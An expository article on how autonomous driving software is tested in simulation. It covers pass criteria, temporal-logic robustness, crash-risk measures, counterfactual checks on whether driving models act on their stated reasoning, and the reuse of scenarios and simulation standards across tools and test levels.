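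The oracle then checks the rule from the moment the other car enters the lane to the end of the run. If the simulator records positions every 0.1 s, the smallest recorded gap in the cut-in differs from the true one by less than 1 cm, because both cars are moving at nearly the same speed when they are closest. But a car that crosses a junction at 20 m/s moves 2 m between two records, and its corner could clip the ego vehicle without either record showing an overlap. For crossing traffic, testers need shorter intervals or a physics engine that reports every contact.

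The rule also needs a tolerance, because slight differences between repeated runs may change the verdict. If runs differ by up to 1 cm, the oracle can return "inconclusive" when the smallest distance is between 1.99 and 2.01 m, and the testers can rerun those cases.

Finally, the oracle combines several rules. In the simplest method, a run passes only if it meets all of them, for example by avoiding collisions, keeping enough distance, obeying traffic laws and reaching the destination. Testers should still keep the verdict for each rule, because an engineer who sees only an overall "fail" can't tell whether the car hit someone or arrived ten seconds late.

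### A distance rule in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. In this language, the rule that the distance d must always exceed 2 m is

G (d(t) > 2),

where G means "at every moment of the run". The logic also assigns each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For this rule, the value is the smallest distance minus 2:

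ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2).

In the cut-in example, the other car is 8 m/s slower and the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second. From a starting gap of 12 m, the smallest distance is 2.67 m and the robustness is 0.67. From 10 m, the smallest distance is 0.67 m and the robustness is −1.33. Neither run ends in a collision, but the second breaks the rule.

The value also shows how much measurement error would change a verdict. The 12 m run would still pass if every recorded distance were off by 0.5 m, but it would fail if they were all 0.7 m too high.

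Another operator, F, means "at some moment", and its robustness is a maximum instead of a minimum. The rule F[0, 0.6] (b(t) > 3) requires the ego vehicle's braking, b, to exceed 3 m/s² at some point in the first 0.6 s after the cut-in. In the example, b reaches 6 m/s² after 0.5 s, so the robustness is 3. If the software took 0.7 s to react, b would be zero throughout the interval and the robustness would be −3.

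When two rules must both hold, the combined robustness is the smaller of their values. This gives the correct pass or fail result but can compare values in different units. In the 12 m run, the time to collision falls to 0.94 s, so a rule that requires more than 1 s has a robustness of −0.06 s. The smaller of 0.67 m and −0.06 s is negative, so the run correctly fails. But a breach of 0.5 s is not necessarily milder than one of 1.33 m, so testers who use robustness to guide a search should first put the rules on a common scale.

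The distance rule also gives every crash the same score. The ego vehicle hits the other car at 2 m/s when the starting gap is 9 m and at 7.2 m/s when the gap is 5 m, but both runs have a smallest distance of zero and a robustness of −2. To rank crashes by severity, the testers also need the impact speed.

### Measuring how close a run came to a crash

A collision check is the least disputable criterion, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a run with a comfortable margin, so testers also use measures of danger. The table applies three of these measures to the cut-in.

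| Starting gap | Outcome | Smallest distance | Smallest time to collision | Required braking after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m | No collision | 4.67 m | 1.25 s | 3.2 m/s² |
| 12 m | No collision | 2.67 m | 0.94 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 10 m | No collision | 0.67 m | 0.47 s | 5.3 m/s² |
| 9 m | Collision at 2 m/s | 0 | 0 | 6.4 m/s² |

Time to collision misses the common danger of one car following another too closely at the same speed, because the gap is not closing. At 28 m/s, a car 2 m behind another has an infinite time to collision, although its driver would have only 0.07 s to react if the car in front stopped instantly. A separate rule for following distance covers this case.

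Required braking is the constant deceleration that would just prevent a collision, v²/(2g) for a closing speed v and a remaining gap g. Testers can compare it with the vehicle's maximum deceleration. The ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², so braking alone could no longer prevent the crash in the last row, where the required braking is 6.4 m/s². On a slippery road where the vehicle can brake at only 2.9 m/s², even the 14 m cut-in would end in a collision. A fixed limit on the time to collision does not account for grip.

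When two road users' paths cross, testers can use the post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. If a pedestrian leaves that point at 3.0 s and the car reaches it at 3.4 s, the post-encroachment time is 0.4 s.

Li and colleagues stress the difference between a violation that happened and a risk inferred only from a measure such as time to collision. A time to collision of 0.94 s may be alarming on a motorway but routine in a slow queue, so a limit that suits one domain can produce many false alarms in another.

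### Traffic rules and reference drivers

A driver can break the law without endangering anyone, so traffic rules need their own checks. Li and colleagues find that most test methods either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones. A program can check a red-light rule using only the color of the light and the positions of the stop line and the car. Checking who had priority at a junction requires data on which lanes cross, which of them has priority and which vehicles are about to use them. Simulators such as CARLA often don't provide this data, so testers have to add it. They also have to turn legal terms such as "safe distance" into numbers.

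A reference driver is a model of a competent driver that testers use to judge whether a crash could have been avoided. They run the same scenario with the model in place of the driving software. The software fails if it crashes and the model doesn't, but if both crash, the testers don't count the result against the software.

The verdict then depends on the driver model. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a crash from 12 m is a failure under UN Regulation No. 157, which treats crashes from beyond 8.13 m as avoidable. The same crash is excusable if the model is a human driver with a reaction time of 0.92 s, because the limit rises to 12.69 m. Using a reference driver that only brakes would also excuse crashes that a swerve could have prevented. Li and colleagues similarly object to calculating the safe response with a reference controller, since a scenario the controller cannot handle may still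 have a solution.

### Criteria that give the wrong verdict

The check that decides whether a run passed should cover progress as well as collisions, because a car that never moves rarely hits anything. In Li and colleagues' lane-change tests, Autoware made no progress from any of its four starting states, however much room it had. Apollo was needlessly cautious in 12.7% of tests in which it had to merge at a yield sign. A check for collisions alone would have passed all of these runs. A time limit for reaching the destination corrects this, but a very tight one favors software that forces its way into traffic. Testers can avoid both errors by setting the limit at, say, 20% more time than the reference driver needs.

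Other criteria count a crash as the ego vehicle's failure even when someone else caused it. Li and colleagues collected several examples. In one test method, which placed the other vehicles at random and drove them at constant speed, those vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 crashes. With the search tool AV-Fuzzer, other vehicles were at fault in 151 of 192 crashes (78.6%). On the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark, 25 of 104 crashes were not the ego vehicle's fault.

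One recommendation is to use short scenarios in which the ego vehicle has to give way and everyone else obeys the traffic rules, so that responsibility for a crash is clear from the start. Such scenarios exclude the reckless drivers that vehicles meet on real roads. Testers who want to include them need a reference driver or a case-by-case analysis. Some researchers use language models for that analysis, but the models' judgments sometimes differ from people's.

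Even when every verdict is correct, the number of failed runs can overstate the number of separate problems. The test generator DoppelTest produced 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in objects that had no bearing on the ego vehicle's decisions.

An aggregate score can hide serious failures. CARLA benchmarks commonly report a driving score as the main result, as *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2024) explains. This score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for infractions. If each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that finishes the route but hits another car scores 60, which is higher than the 50 given to a car that stops safely halfway.

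A driving score can be high even when many runs fail. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports both driving scores and success rates on Bench2Drive. The driving model SparseDriveV2 scored 89.15 but failed 30% of its runs, and Hydra-NeXt scored 73.86 but failed half. Even if every successful Hydra-NeXt run scored 100, its failed runs would have averaged about 48 points. Testers can keep scores from hiding serious failures by reporting collisions and other serious breaches separately and never letting good results elsewhere offset them.

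### Distance from the human driver's path

Many researchers used to score driving software by how far its planned path lay from the path a human driver took in the same situation. The usual measure, average displacement error, is the mean distance between the two paths at matching times. It can be computed from a recording without a simulator, but it counts every departure from the human's path as an error, including safe ones.

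Average displacement error can be small even when the car leaves the road. KE:SAI, the group behind the NAVSIM benchmark, gives an example based on a recorded drive at 100 km/h. If the software stays in its lane but slows to 70 km/h, the error is 18.75 m. If it keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road, the error is only 0.90 m. The first figure is large because a car that is 30 km/h slower falls behind by 8.33 m every second. Averaged over eight points half a second apart, at a mean time of 2.25 s, that gives 8.33 × 2.25 = 18.75 m. Errors along the road grow quickly with time, while an error to the side can be fatal at less than 2 m.

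*NAVSIM* (2024) concludes that displacement errors don't correlate with closed-loop driving performance. Software that receives no sensor data can do well on this measure by continuing the car's recent motion, because human drivers mostly do the same.

NAVSIM instead simulates the planned path for a few seconds and scores the result. *DynFlowDrive* (2026) lists the five parts of the score: collisions for which the ego vehicle is at fault, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. Leaving that area reduces the score to zero. In a simplified version of the score, the car that slows down gets 0.70 and the one that swerves gets 0.

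*DynFlowDrive* calls NAVSIM a closed-loop benchmark, although the driving software gets no feedback. Later versions of NAVSIM partly address this by adding images rendered for other positions, headings and speeds to test whether the software can recover from a deviation.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected results for eight driving models, which suggest that NAVSIM's score is a useful first filter. The models rank in nearly the same order on NAVSIM as on the closed-loop Bench2Drive, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. But the absolute scores are misleading. UniAD scored 83.4 on NAVSIM and succeeded in only 16% of its closed-loop runs. SafeDrive scored higher than VADv2 on NAVSIM (91.6 to 89.3) but had a lower closed-loop driving score (66.77 to 76.15). Eight models are too few to establish how reliable the ranking is.

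### Passing by luck

All the criteria so far are based on where the car went. Koopman and Wagner also want vehicles to pass "for the right reason". Fadaie, citing their work, explains that a car that leaves enough room around an obstacle may never have detected it. It might hit the same obstacle on the next run, or 2,000 runs later.

Koopman, Kane and Black note that a path planner that makes random choices may pick a path that happens to miss a pedestrian, or the software may steer away in response to something unrelated. They add that a perception system can detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another that a human would see as identical.

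Software can often pass a test by luck. Li and colleagues describe a car that joins a main road at constant speed and ignores the traffic on it. Another car approaches the same merge point at the same speed. If a collision requires both cars to be within 5 m of the merge point at the same time, it can happen only if their starting distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. If testers draw both distances at random between 0 and 100 m, the difference exceeds 10 m in 81% of the tests, and software that ignores the other car passes all of these.

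Li and colleagues call such a result a false acceptance. They propose using only tests that the ego vehicle would fail if it kept its speed, and then checking that it changed its speed. Testers learn nothing from a green light that the car can reach without slowing down, because careful and reckless software would do the same. For the merge, this means keeping only the 19% of cases in which blind software would crash. This excludes passes that the car could get just by keeping its speed, but the car may still have slowed down for a reason unrelated to what is being tested, such as a shadow or a bend.

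### Observation points inside the software

Koopman and Wagner's observation points can help testers find out why the car slowed down. In software with separate components, these points naturally go at the connections between components.

| After this component | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Estimated position and heading | True position and heading |
| Perception | Type, position and speed of each object, and when the software first detected it | Objects in the simulated world |
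| Prediction | Expected paths and their probabilities | Paths that road users then took |
| Planning | Chosen path, rejected paths, and the objects that ruled them out | Objects that should have mattered |
| Control | Steering and braking commands | Planned path and actual motion |

In a pedestrian test, these records could show that perception detected the pedestrian at 1.2 s, the prediction component forecast at 1.3 s that they would cross, and the planner rejected the straight path because of them at 1.4 s. If braking began at 1.0 s, the pedestrian can't have been the reason. As with Apollo's planner, recording messages between components disturbs the run less than recording inside the components.

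Comparing the perceived world with the true one needs its own pass criterion. Singh and colleagues suggest counting an object as correctly perceived if the software assigns it to the right class and its bounding box overlaps the true one by more than a set threshold. Because the accuracy needed depends on the situation, they also propose adding errors to the perceived world at each step and rerunning the planner to find which errors the vehicle can tolerate in each scenario.

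The cut-in shows why a single requirement doesn't fit every case. In the 12 m run, the car has 2.67 m to spare, so the software could detect the other car a third of a second later and still avoid a collision. At 10 m, a delay of more than 0.08 s would cause one. If perception is 0.2 s late in the 12 m run, the car passes the test, but the record shows a fault that would cause a crash at 10 m.

### Removing the pedestrian

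Records show what the software detected, but not always whether it affected the car's behavior. To test whether a pedestrian did, for example, testers can fork the run before the pedestrian comes into view, remove the pedestrian, and compare the car's path with the original. They also repeat the unchanged run several times to measure how much the path varies when the scene stays the same. If those repetitions differ by 5 cm and removing the pedestrian shifts the path by 2 m, the pedestrian clearly affected the car's behavior.

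Combining this test with the perception record gives four possible results.

| | Path changes without the pedestrian | Path stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception reported the pedestrian** | The software detected the pedestrian and responded | The detection had no effect on the driving |
| **Perception did not report the pedestrian** | Something connected with the pedestrian, such as a shadow, affected the software | The car avoided the pedestrian by luck |

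A car may keep the same path without being at fault, because the pedestrian was too far away to matter. In that case, the test was too easy. Testers can check this by moving the pedestrian into the car's path and running the scenario again.

A changed path doesn't prove that the software recognized the pedestrian. It might brake for any upright object of about the same height. Replacing the pedestrian with a post of the same size would show whether the software distinguishes between them, which matters because only the pedestrian might step into the road.

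### End-to-end drivers and their stated reasons

An end-to-end driver is a single neural network that turns camera images into a path or steering, with no list of detected objects between perception and planning. Recent vision-language-action models seem to offer a replacement for that list, because they write a short explanation, such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they produce a path. If the path followed from the text, the text would be an observation point in plain language.

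Several studies tested this assumption and found little support for it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the planned paths, but removing information about the car's motion and route made them much worse. An analysis of the network's attention, which indicates the inputs it uses most, also suggested that it relied on that information rather than on the reasoning.

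*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) removed the reasoning text from existing models. Three of them (Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA) then planned slightly better and one (OneVL) slightly worse, with differences close to the normal variation between runs. When the researchers instead made the text increasingly random until it became nonsense, the agreement between text and driving fell sharply, but the driving worsened much less.

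*CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory explanations for the same scene, with text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion.

The most careful test of a fixed model comes from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took each model's own explanation and reversed its decision, replaced it with one from another scene, or deleted it. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also rephrased the text without changing its meaning. They then calculated

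effect of the meaning = path change after the edit − path change after the rephrasing.

In four driving models, the effect was small compared with what happened when the researchers blanked out the cameras.

The experiments show that testers can't accept a model's sentence about a pedestrian as evidence that the car braked because of the pedestrian. They don't show that these models drive unsafely, because ignoring an edited explanation isn't necessarily bad driving. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone inserts the text "the path ahead is clear", the car ought to brake anyway.

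Manalu and colleagues' second test avoids this difficulty by changing the scene instead of the text. They edited the camera images to remove the object named in the model's explanation, then had the model generate a new explanation and path. The image-editing program also had to remove shadows, reflections and glare, because the red glow of a tail light can show that a car was there. After manual checks, they had 104 to 164 usable objects for each of three models. From both tests, they conclude that the models' explanations are only weakly connected to their driving.

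Testers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activations whether a pedestrian is present. A successful probe shows that the network contains this information, but not that the network uses it to steer. Removing the pedestrian from the scene is therefore a more useful check for an end-to-end driver, and it requires no access to the network's internals. This is easier in a game engine than in recorded images, because the simulator removes the shadow along with the pedestrian.

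### When outward behavior is enough

One objection is that none of this matters if the car drives well. Passengers and pedestrians care about what the car does, and a system that passes by luck will eventually fail if it faces enough varied tests. In the merge example, software that ignores the other car passes a single random test 81% of the time but would pass 20 in a row only 1.5% of the time.

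This argument holds for frequent faults, provided the tests vary the relevant conditions. Koopman, Kane and Black note that changing vehicles' positions and speeds probably does little to reveal whether a perception system has merely adapted to the test images. If every pedestrian wears the same coat in the same light, thousands of runs test perception little more than a single run would.

The argument weakens as faults become rarer. Suppose the software overlooks the other car in 2% of merges and makes no other mistakes. It crashes only if the two cars also meet, which happens in 0.38% of all runs. Testers who look only for crashes need 787 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If they instead compare the perception record with the true scene, they need 149 runs for the same chance of seeing a missed car, because they also detect misses that don't lead to a crash.

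Even large numbers of runs can't establish a very low failure rate without further assumptions. Li and colleagues put the required failure rate at about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence from outward behavior alone would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. Waymo's 25,000 virtual cars could do this in 500 days if they drove continuously in real time. The result would apply only to that version of the software, and only if the simulated traffic matched real traffic. Internal observations can reveal a weak component long before it causes a crash, but they don't remove these conditions.

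### What one pass implies about another

Testers often assume that software that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues call software with this property rational, and checked eight open driving systems for it. Four had separate components (Apollo, Autoware, and the drivers supplied with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators) and four used end-to-end learning (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive).

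In each test, the ego vehicle had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction in front of an approaching car, with a stationary car farther along its path. The researchers calculated the hardest case that the ego vehicle could manage. For example, if it needs 2 s to reach the crossing point and the other car approaches at 14 m/s, that car must start at least 28 m away. The stationary car must also be far enough ahead for the ego vehicle to stop behind it. The researchers then varied both distances around these limits.

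Near the limits, all eight systems sometimes pulled out when they should have waited. Transfuser did so in 71.5% of tests at junctions with yield signs. More troubling, five of the eight systems, including all four end-to-end drivers, crashed in some easier tests after passing harder ones, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3% in the affected scenarios. LMDrive also changed its decision for no good reason. It merged ahead of a car 35 m away, but when the researchers added another car 10 m behind that one, it waited for both.

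A second assumption is that if a run succeeds, the system would also succeed when started from any state along the way. Li and colleagues call this property determinacy. Unlike determinism, it lets the software choose among several maneuvers, but the software must carry out the chosen one consistently from any point in it. None of the eight systems had determinacy when accelerating, and only LGSVL's driver had it when braking. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop when it started a test at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s.

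CARLA's driver crossed a junction safely from a starting speed of 5 m/s. After 2.7 m, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the approaching car was 20.75 m away. When the researchers started a new test from exactly those values, the driver accelerated more gently and collided. Missing internal memory, as in an incomplete fork, may explain some of these differences. Whatever the cause, a pass from one starting point was not evidence that the driver would pass from another.

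Li and colleagues conclude that current tests can't provide strong guarantees, and that developers should design driving software to be rational and determinate, which they doubt is possible for end-to-end networks. They tested open systems in simple scenarios, so the failure rates may not apply to commercial vehicles. The logical problem still applies to those vehicles, because if software may fail an easier test after passing a harder one, testers can't test only the hardest cut-ins and assume the rest are safe.

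The conclusion undermines statistical estimates less. A random sample of cut-ins from real traffic gives a valid estimate of the failure rate for such traffic even if the software is irrational, because the estimate doesn't depend on inferring one result from another.

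## Reusing components, scenarios and test suites

A vehicle that passes one cut-in test may fail another, so testers need many scenarios, and rebuilding them for every project would be expensive. Testers can reuse simulation models, the interfaces that connect those models to other software, scenarios with their pass criteria, and whole regression suites, the sets of tests that developers repeat on every new release.

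### Simulation models

Fadaie's example of reuse is AirSim, which Microsoft created in 2017. It includes models of an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a barometer, a magnetometer and a GPS receiver. The developers wrote them as C++ header files, which a programmer can copy into another project without the rest of the simulator. Each model also has an abstract interface, a fixed list of functions that other code can call. This lets a programmer replace one GPS model with another without changing the code that uses it.

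Models of sensors such as GPS are easy to separate from a simulator because they need only a few numbers as input. A GPS model can take the vehicle's true position and add an error. A camera model needs a rendered scene, which in AirSim comes from the Unreal game engine. Models of the sensors that matter most in a cut-in test, such as cameras, are therefore harder to reuse.

Microsoft has since archived AirSim. The code is still available but will receive no further updates, according to Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform*. Former AirSim engineers now develop a successor, which IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim* describes as a platform for drones, robots and other autonomous systems. According to IAMAI Simulations' *Transitioning from AirSim*, moving an existing environment to the successor includes deleting the old plugin, editing the project file and choosing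 a new game mode. Another version of AirSim still supports cars, and Cosys-Lab's *AirSim APIs* includes a short program for controlling one. Open-source code can save a team months of work, but if the original developers stop maintaining it, the team may have to do so for as long as its tests depend on it.

### What the standards cover

Standard formats make reuse less dependent on a single product. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and software companies, publishes most of the standard formats used in driving simulation. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a more general standard from the Modelica Association.

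| Standard | Latest version | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDRIVE | 1.9.0 (May 2026) | Roads, lanes, markings, signals | Moving traffic, trees, buildings |
| OpenSCENARIO XML | 1.4.0 (May 2026) | Maneuvers, paths and what triggers them | Pass criteria |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | 2.2.0 (March 2026) | Scenarios at several levels of detail, with checks and coverage measures | Exact road geometry |
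| Open Simulation Interface (OSI) | 3.7.0 (July 2024) | Messages with true positions, sensor data and traffic commands | How a sensor or driver behaves |
| FMI | 3.0.2 (November 2024) | A package for a simulation model, with its inputs and outputs | The meaning of driving data |

An OpenDRIVE file attaches every lane to a reference line along the road and records which lanes connect, so simulated vehicles can follow a route through a junction. ASAM (2026) notes that rendering the complete environment requires other formats for objects such as trees and buildings. Two simulators can therefore load the same road and produce different camera images. These differences can change what a perception system detects, but they don't affect a planner that receives true positions.

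OpenSCENARIO has two languages. In the XML version, a condition such as reaching a set distance from another car triggers an action such as a lane change. ASAM (2026) intends it for precise scenarios that testers combine with a separate test specification. The cut-in and its pass criterion may then be in different files, and a team that receives only the scenario file has to choose its own criterion, which can determine whether the vehicle passes, as with the earlier cut-in at 12 m.

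The DSL version is a programming language in which testers can include the checks in the scenario. It also lets them build complex scenarios from simple ones (ASAM, 2026). A tester could write the cut-in once and reuse it in a scenario where the other car then brakes. The two languages are not compatible, according to ASAM's *Backward compatibility*, but ASAM wants to make it easier to generate concrete XML scenarios from abstract DSL ones.

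Software often lags behind the standards. MathWorks' scenario editor exports OpenSCENARIO XML 1.0 or 1.1, and its *ASAM Standards Support in MATLAB, Simulink, and RoadRunner* lists OpenDRIVE versions 1.4 to 1.7. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) reports that older programs for running the DSL in CARLA stop with syntax errors when they read the standard's final libraries. *OSC2Runner* (2026) adds that these programs don't run simultaneous actions deterministically, so the timing of a scenario drifts.

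### A standard scenario that fits only one simulator

Gamage and Gamage wrote a compiler that translates version 2.1 of the DSL into actions in CARLA. They estimate that a typical scenario takes 20 to 50 lines in the DSL, compared with 150 to 300 in XML. In their example, a truck overtakes the ego vehicle, cuts in and brakes sharply.

Parts of this scenario would work almost anywhere. The truck starts 5 m behind the ego vehicle in the lane to its right and overtakes at about 20 km/h above a speed set for the ego vehicle. If a tester raises that speed from 35 to 50 km/h, the truck's speed automatically rises from 55 to 70 km/h.

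Other parts work only in CARLA. The file refers to one of CARLA's maps and to its models of a Tesla and a truck, and it places an obstacle at exact map coordinates. A tester using another simulator would have to replace all of these, even if that simulator fully supported the DSL. The scenario also prescribes the ego vehicle's evasive lane change, which a tester would have to delete to let the driving software under test decide what to do. Testers can make scenarios easier to reuse in other simulators by describing positions relative to lanes and vehicles, and by keeping the names of maps and vehicle models in a separate file for each simulator.

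### Moving traffic models and driving software

In *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) combined two of the standards, OSI and FMI, to move a model of a human driver between OpenPASS, CARLA and CarMaker. OSI messages, defined by ASAM (2024), carry commands and the true positions of surrounding objects to the driver model, and return its vehicle's new state to the simulator. FMI packages the model as a ZIP file containing its program code and a description of its inputs and outputs. More than 280 tools support this format, according to the FMI Project's *The leading standard to exchange dynamic simulation models*.

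FMI and OSI can't be combined without an additional specification, because FMI models usually exchange individual numbers, while an OSI message may list dozens of vehicles and lanes. This specification stores the message in shared memory and passes only its address through FMI. OpenPASS and CarMaker can load FMI models directly, but CARLA needs extra software.

Geller and colleagues wanted the model to run unmodified in each simulator and to behave in a functionally equivalent way under identical conditions. They report consistent behavior in all three. This is good evidence that traffic models can be portable, but some tests require a stricter standard than functional equivalence. Two drivers can change lanes similarly and still leave gaps that differ by 35 cm, which is enough to reverse the result in the earlier cut-in at 9 m. The researchers also did not evaluate determinism or real-time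 performance.

Driving software is harder to move between simulators. Osikowicz and colleagues wanted to test both CARLA and MetaDrive but found that no driver built for CARLA could run in MetaDrive without substantial adaptation, because the simulators have different sensor models, data formats and interfaces. A common message format would solve only part of this problem. TransFuser++, the driver they used in CARLA, was trained on CARLA's camera images and lidar data, so it might drive badly in another simulator even if the data arrived in the right format.

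The researchers couldn't reuse the scenarios or pass criteria either. They found no established equivalent of Bench2Drive for MetaDrive, so they generated their own scenarios. They checked eleven safety requirements in CARLA and four in MetaDrive, which has no pedestrians or stop signs. Only three requirements were essentially the same in both: no collisions with other vehicles, no driving out of the lane, and reaching the destination in time.

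### From a server to a test track

Testers can also reuse a scenario at different test levels. They might run the cut-in thousands of times with software in the loop, repeat some of the runs with hardware in the loop, and stage a few on a test track. At every level the other car has to cut in 12 m ahead at a closing speed of 8 m/s, but many other parts of the test change.

| | Software in the loop | Hardware in the loop | Test track |
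|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software runs on | A server | The vehicle's computer | The vehicle's computer |
| Sensor data | Simulated | Simulated, in the format the real sensors use | Real |
| Clock | Can pause or run fast | Real time | Real time |
| Other car | Simulated | Simulated | Real car or soft dummy |
| Positions used for the verdict | Exact | Exact | Measured |

**Hardware in the loop** requires engineers to build the driving software for the vehicle's computer and convert the simulated data into the signals that computer expects. The simulator can no longer pause while the software computes. At 30 updates a second, it has about 33 ms to produce each set of sensor data, so testers may have to simplify the scene. They also can't speed up a run. If each of the 3,640 cut-ins lasts 20 s, one test rig needs more than 20 hours, not counting resets.

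Engineers can check some of this earlier with virtual control units, software copies of a vehicle's electronic control units. In July 2025, the FMI Project (2025) released an extension to FMI that adds network communication between these units. Testers can use it to find a wrongly formatted braking message while the whole test still runs on a server.

On a test track, people or robots carry out a scenario less precisely than a simulator does. If the other car changes lanes 0.1 s late, the gap shrinks from 12 m to 11.2 m. Even if the ego vehicle reacts and brakes as before, its smallest distance to the other car falls from 2.67 m to 1.87 m. The run then fails a rule that requires 2 m, although the software behaved the same way. Testers therefore have to measure the actual gap and speeds and compare the result with a simulation that uses those values. They also have to allow for errors in the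 measured positions.

Scenarios can also move from the test track into simulation. Fadaie reports that Waymo developed more than 20,000 simulation scenarios at Castle, its private test facility in California. Waymo stages rare or difficult situations there and can reproduce them in simulation from the recorded data.

### AD-EYE

*AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019), from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, describes an early attempt to design a platform for such moves. It lists 23 requirements, several of which concern reuse. The scenario database must not depend on the perception or control software. All driving software on the platform must send its commands in the same format. The platform must support standards such as FMI, and the code it generates must not be tied to particular hardware.

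The researchers wanted a common set of scenarios because carmakers divide the work among specialists whose estimates affect each other. For example, an ego vehicle at 28 m/s that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 79 m to stop for a stationary car. If the brake engineers lower their estimate to 4 m/s², it needs 112 m, and a sensor with a 100 m range is no longer sufficient. If the brake and sensor teams use the same scenarios, rerunning them reveals the conflict.

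AD-EYE keeps the driving software separate from the simulated world, and the two exchange only sensor data and control commands. In its first configuration, a single PC runs both the commercial simulator PreScan and Autoware. In the second, Autoware runs on NVIDIA's Drive PX2, a vehicle computer, and the PC simulates only the world. Mohan and Törngren expected this move to require relatively minor changes to the driving software, but they were still working on it when they published, so the paper gives little evidence of how much effort the design saves.

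The platform also had limits that would matter at later test levels. It connected its programs through ROS, a popular framework for robot software, which gave the researchers a lot of existing code. But ROS could not reproduce the scheduling or guaranteed response times of a vehicle's embedded computer. A braking delay measured on this platform could therefore differ from the delay in a car.

AD-EYE also included a simple safety program that stopped the vehicle if the main software behaved dangerously. In simulation, this program received the true positions of all objects. On a test track, it would need its own sensors, and tests with perfect information could not measure how well it would handle sensor errors.

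### Limits that have to travel with a model

A model can run without errors in a new simulator and still give wrong results there, because its developers checked it only under certain conditions. Suppose they fitted a lidar model to recordings from dry weather, and it detects a stationary car from 100 m away. The ego vehicle in the previous example needs 79 m to stop, so it passes the test with 21 m to spare. Another team then uses the model for a test in heavy rain, where the real sensor would detect the car only from 60 m. The simulated vehicle still stops in time, but a real one would hit the car at about 15 m/s, even if its brakes worked as well as on a dry road.

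To prevent this, developers can provide a list with the model of the distances, weather conditions and object types for which they compared it with the real sensor. FMI is beginning to support this with an extension, described in CIMdata's *Pre-Release of FMI Layered Standard References (FMI-LS-REF) v1.0.0-alpha.1* (2026), that lets developers include related files in a model's package and label their purpose. The FMI Project published a beta version of the extension in July 2026.

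But a description in the package doesn't stop anyone from using the model outside its limits. It is safer to store the limits as numbers that the test program can read. The program can then mark every run where the rain is too heavy or an object is too far away, and testers can exclude those runs from the safety evidence. They should apply this check at each moment of a run, since a car may start within the validated range and drive out of it.

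Physical parts have similar limits. Mohan and Törngren give the example of a carmaker that wants to reuse the front camera of an existing emergency braking system for automated driving. This saves development and testing, but the designers chose the camera's field of view for emergency braking, so the carmaker probably has to add other sensors.

Pass criteria also have limits, so each scenario needs a record of the vehicle, road and driver model it was written for.

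### Shared scenario databases

A database lets several companies or research groups use the same scenarios. PreScan can import data from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), which Mohan and Törngren describe as arguably the largest database of its kind. The German research project PEGASUS also worked on a database of relevant traffic scenarios. ASAM reports that companies, certification agencies and governments are jointly developing libraries of maneuvers for safety tests.

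The origin of a scenario affects how testers can use it. An accident database is a good source of dangerous situations, but it contains few of the many similar situations in which a driver avoided the crash. Testers therefore can't use its share of cut-ins to estimate how often cut-ins occur or end in a collision. It also mostly reflects the mistakes of human drivers, so it might never include failures like Autoware's unexpected stops at roundabouts.

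Reuse also depends on the country. To use a German motorway cut-in scenario in Britain, testers have to mirror the road and may have to change the speeds and signs. A scenario that describes only lanes and relative positions is easier to adapt than a recorded path with fixed coordinates.

AD-EYE requires a database to be independent of the driving software. This is harder when scenarios come from an automated search, because the search may find a crash that depends on one program slowing down at a particular moment. Such scenarios therefore need a record of the software version that originally failed, as well as triggers tied to the ego vehicle's motion.

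### Regression suites

Uber regression-tested every software release by checking it against earlier results. Fadaie describes how staff prepared by manually driving through an area, labeling relevant features in the camera and lidar recordings, grouping them into scenarios, and specifying how the vehicle should behave in each. They then created representative simulation and track tests for current and future releases.

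The old and new versions have to be compared scenario by scenario, because equal totals can hide new failures. If both versions fail 40 of 3,640 cut-ins, the new one may still have corrected ten failures and introduced ten others, including one involving a pedestrian.

Flaky tests also cause false alarms. Suppose 100 of the scenarios each fail in 20% of runs with either version of the software. On average, 16 of them will pass with the old version and fail with the new one (100 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if the developers changed nothing. Another 16 will appear to have improved. Developers should therefore rerun every scenario whose verdict changes, with both versions, before looking for a fault in the new code.

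### Tuning to the suite

The longer developers use a fixed test suite, the less a good result on it proves, most obviously because they correct the failures they see. If the software brakes too late in a cut-in at 12 m, an engineer may adjust a threshold until that test passes, without solving the problem at 12.5 m.

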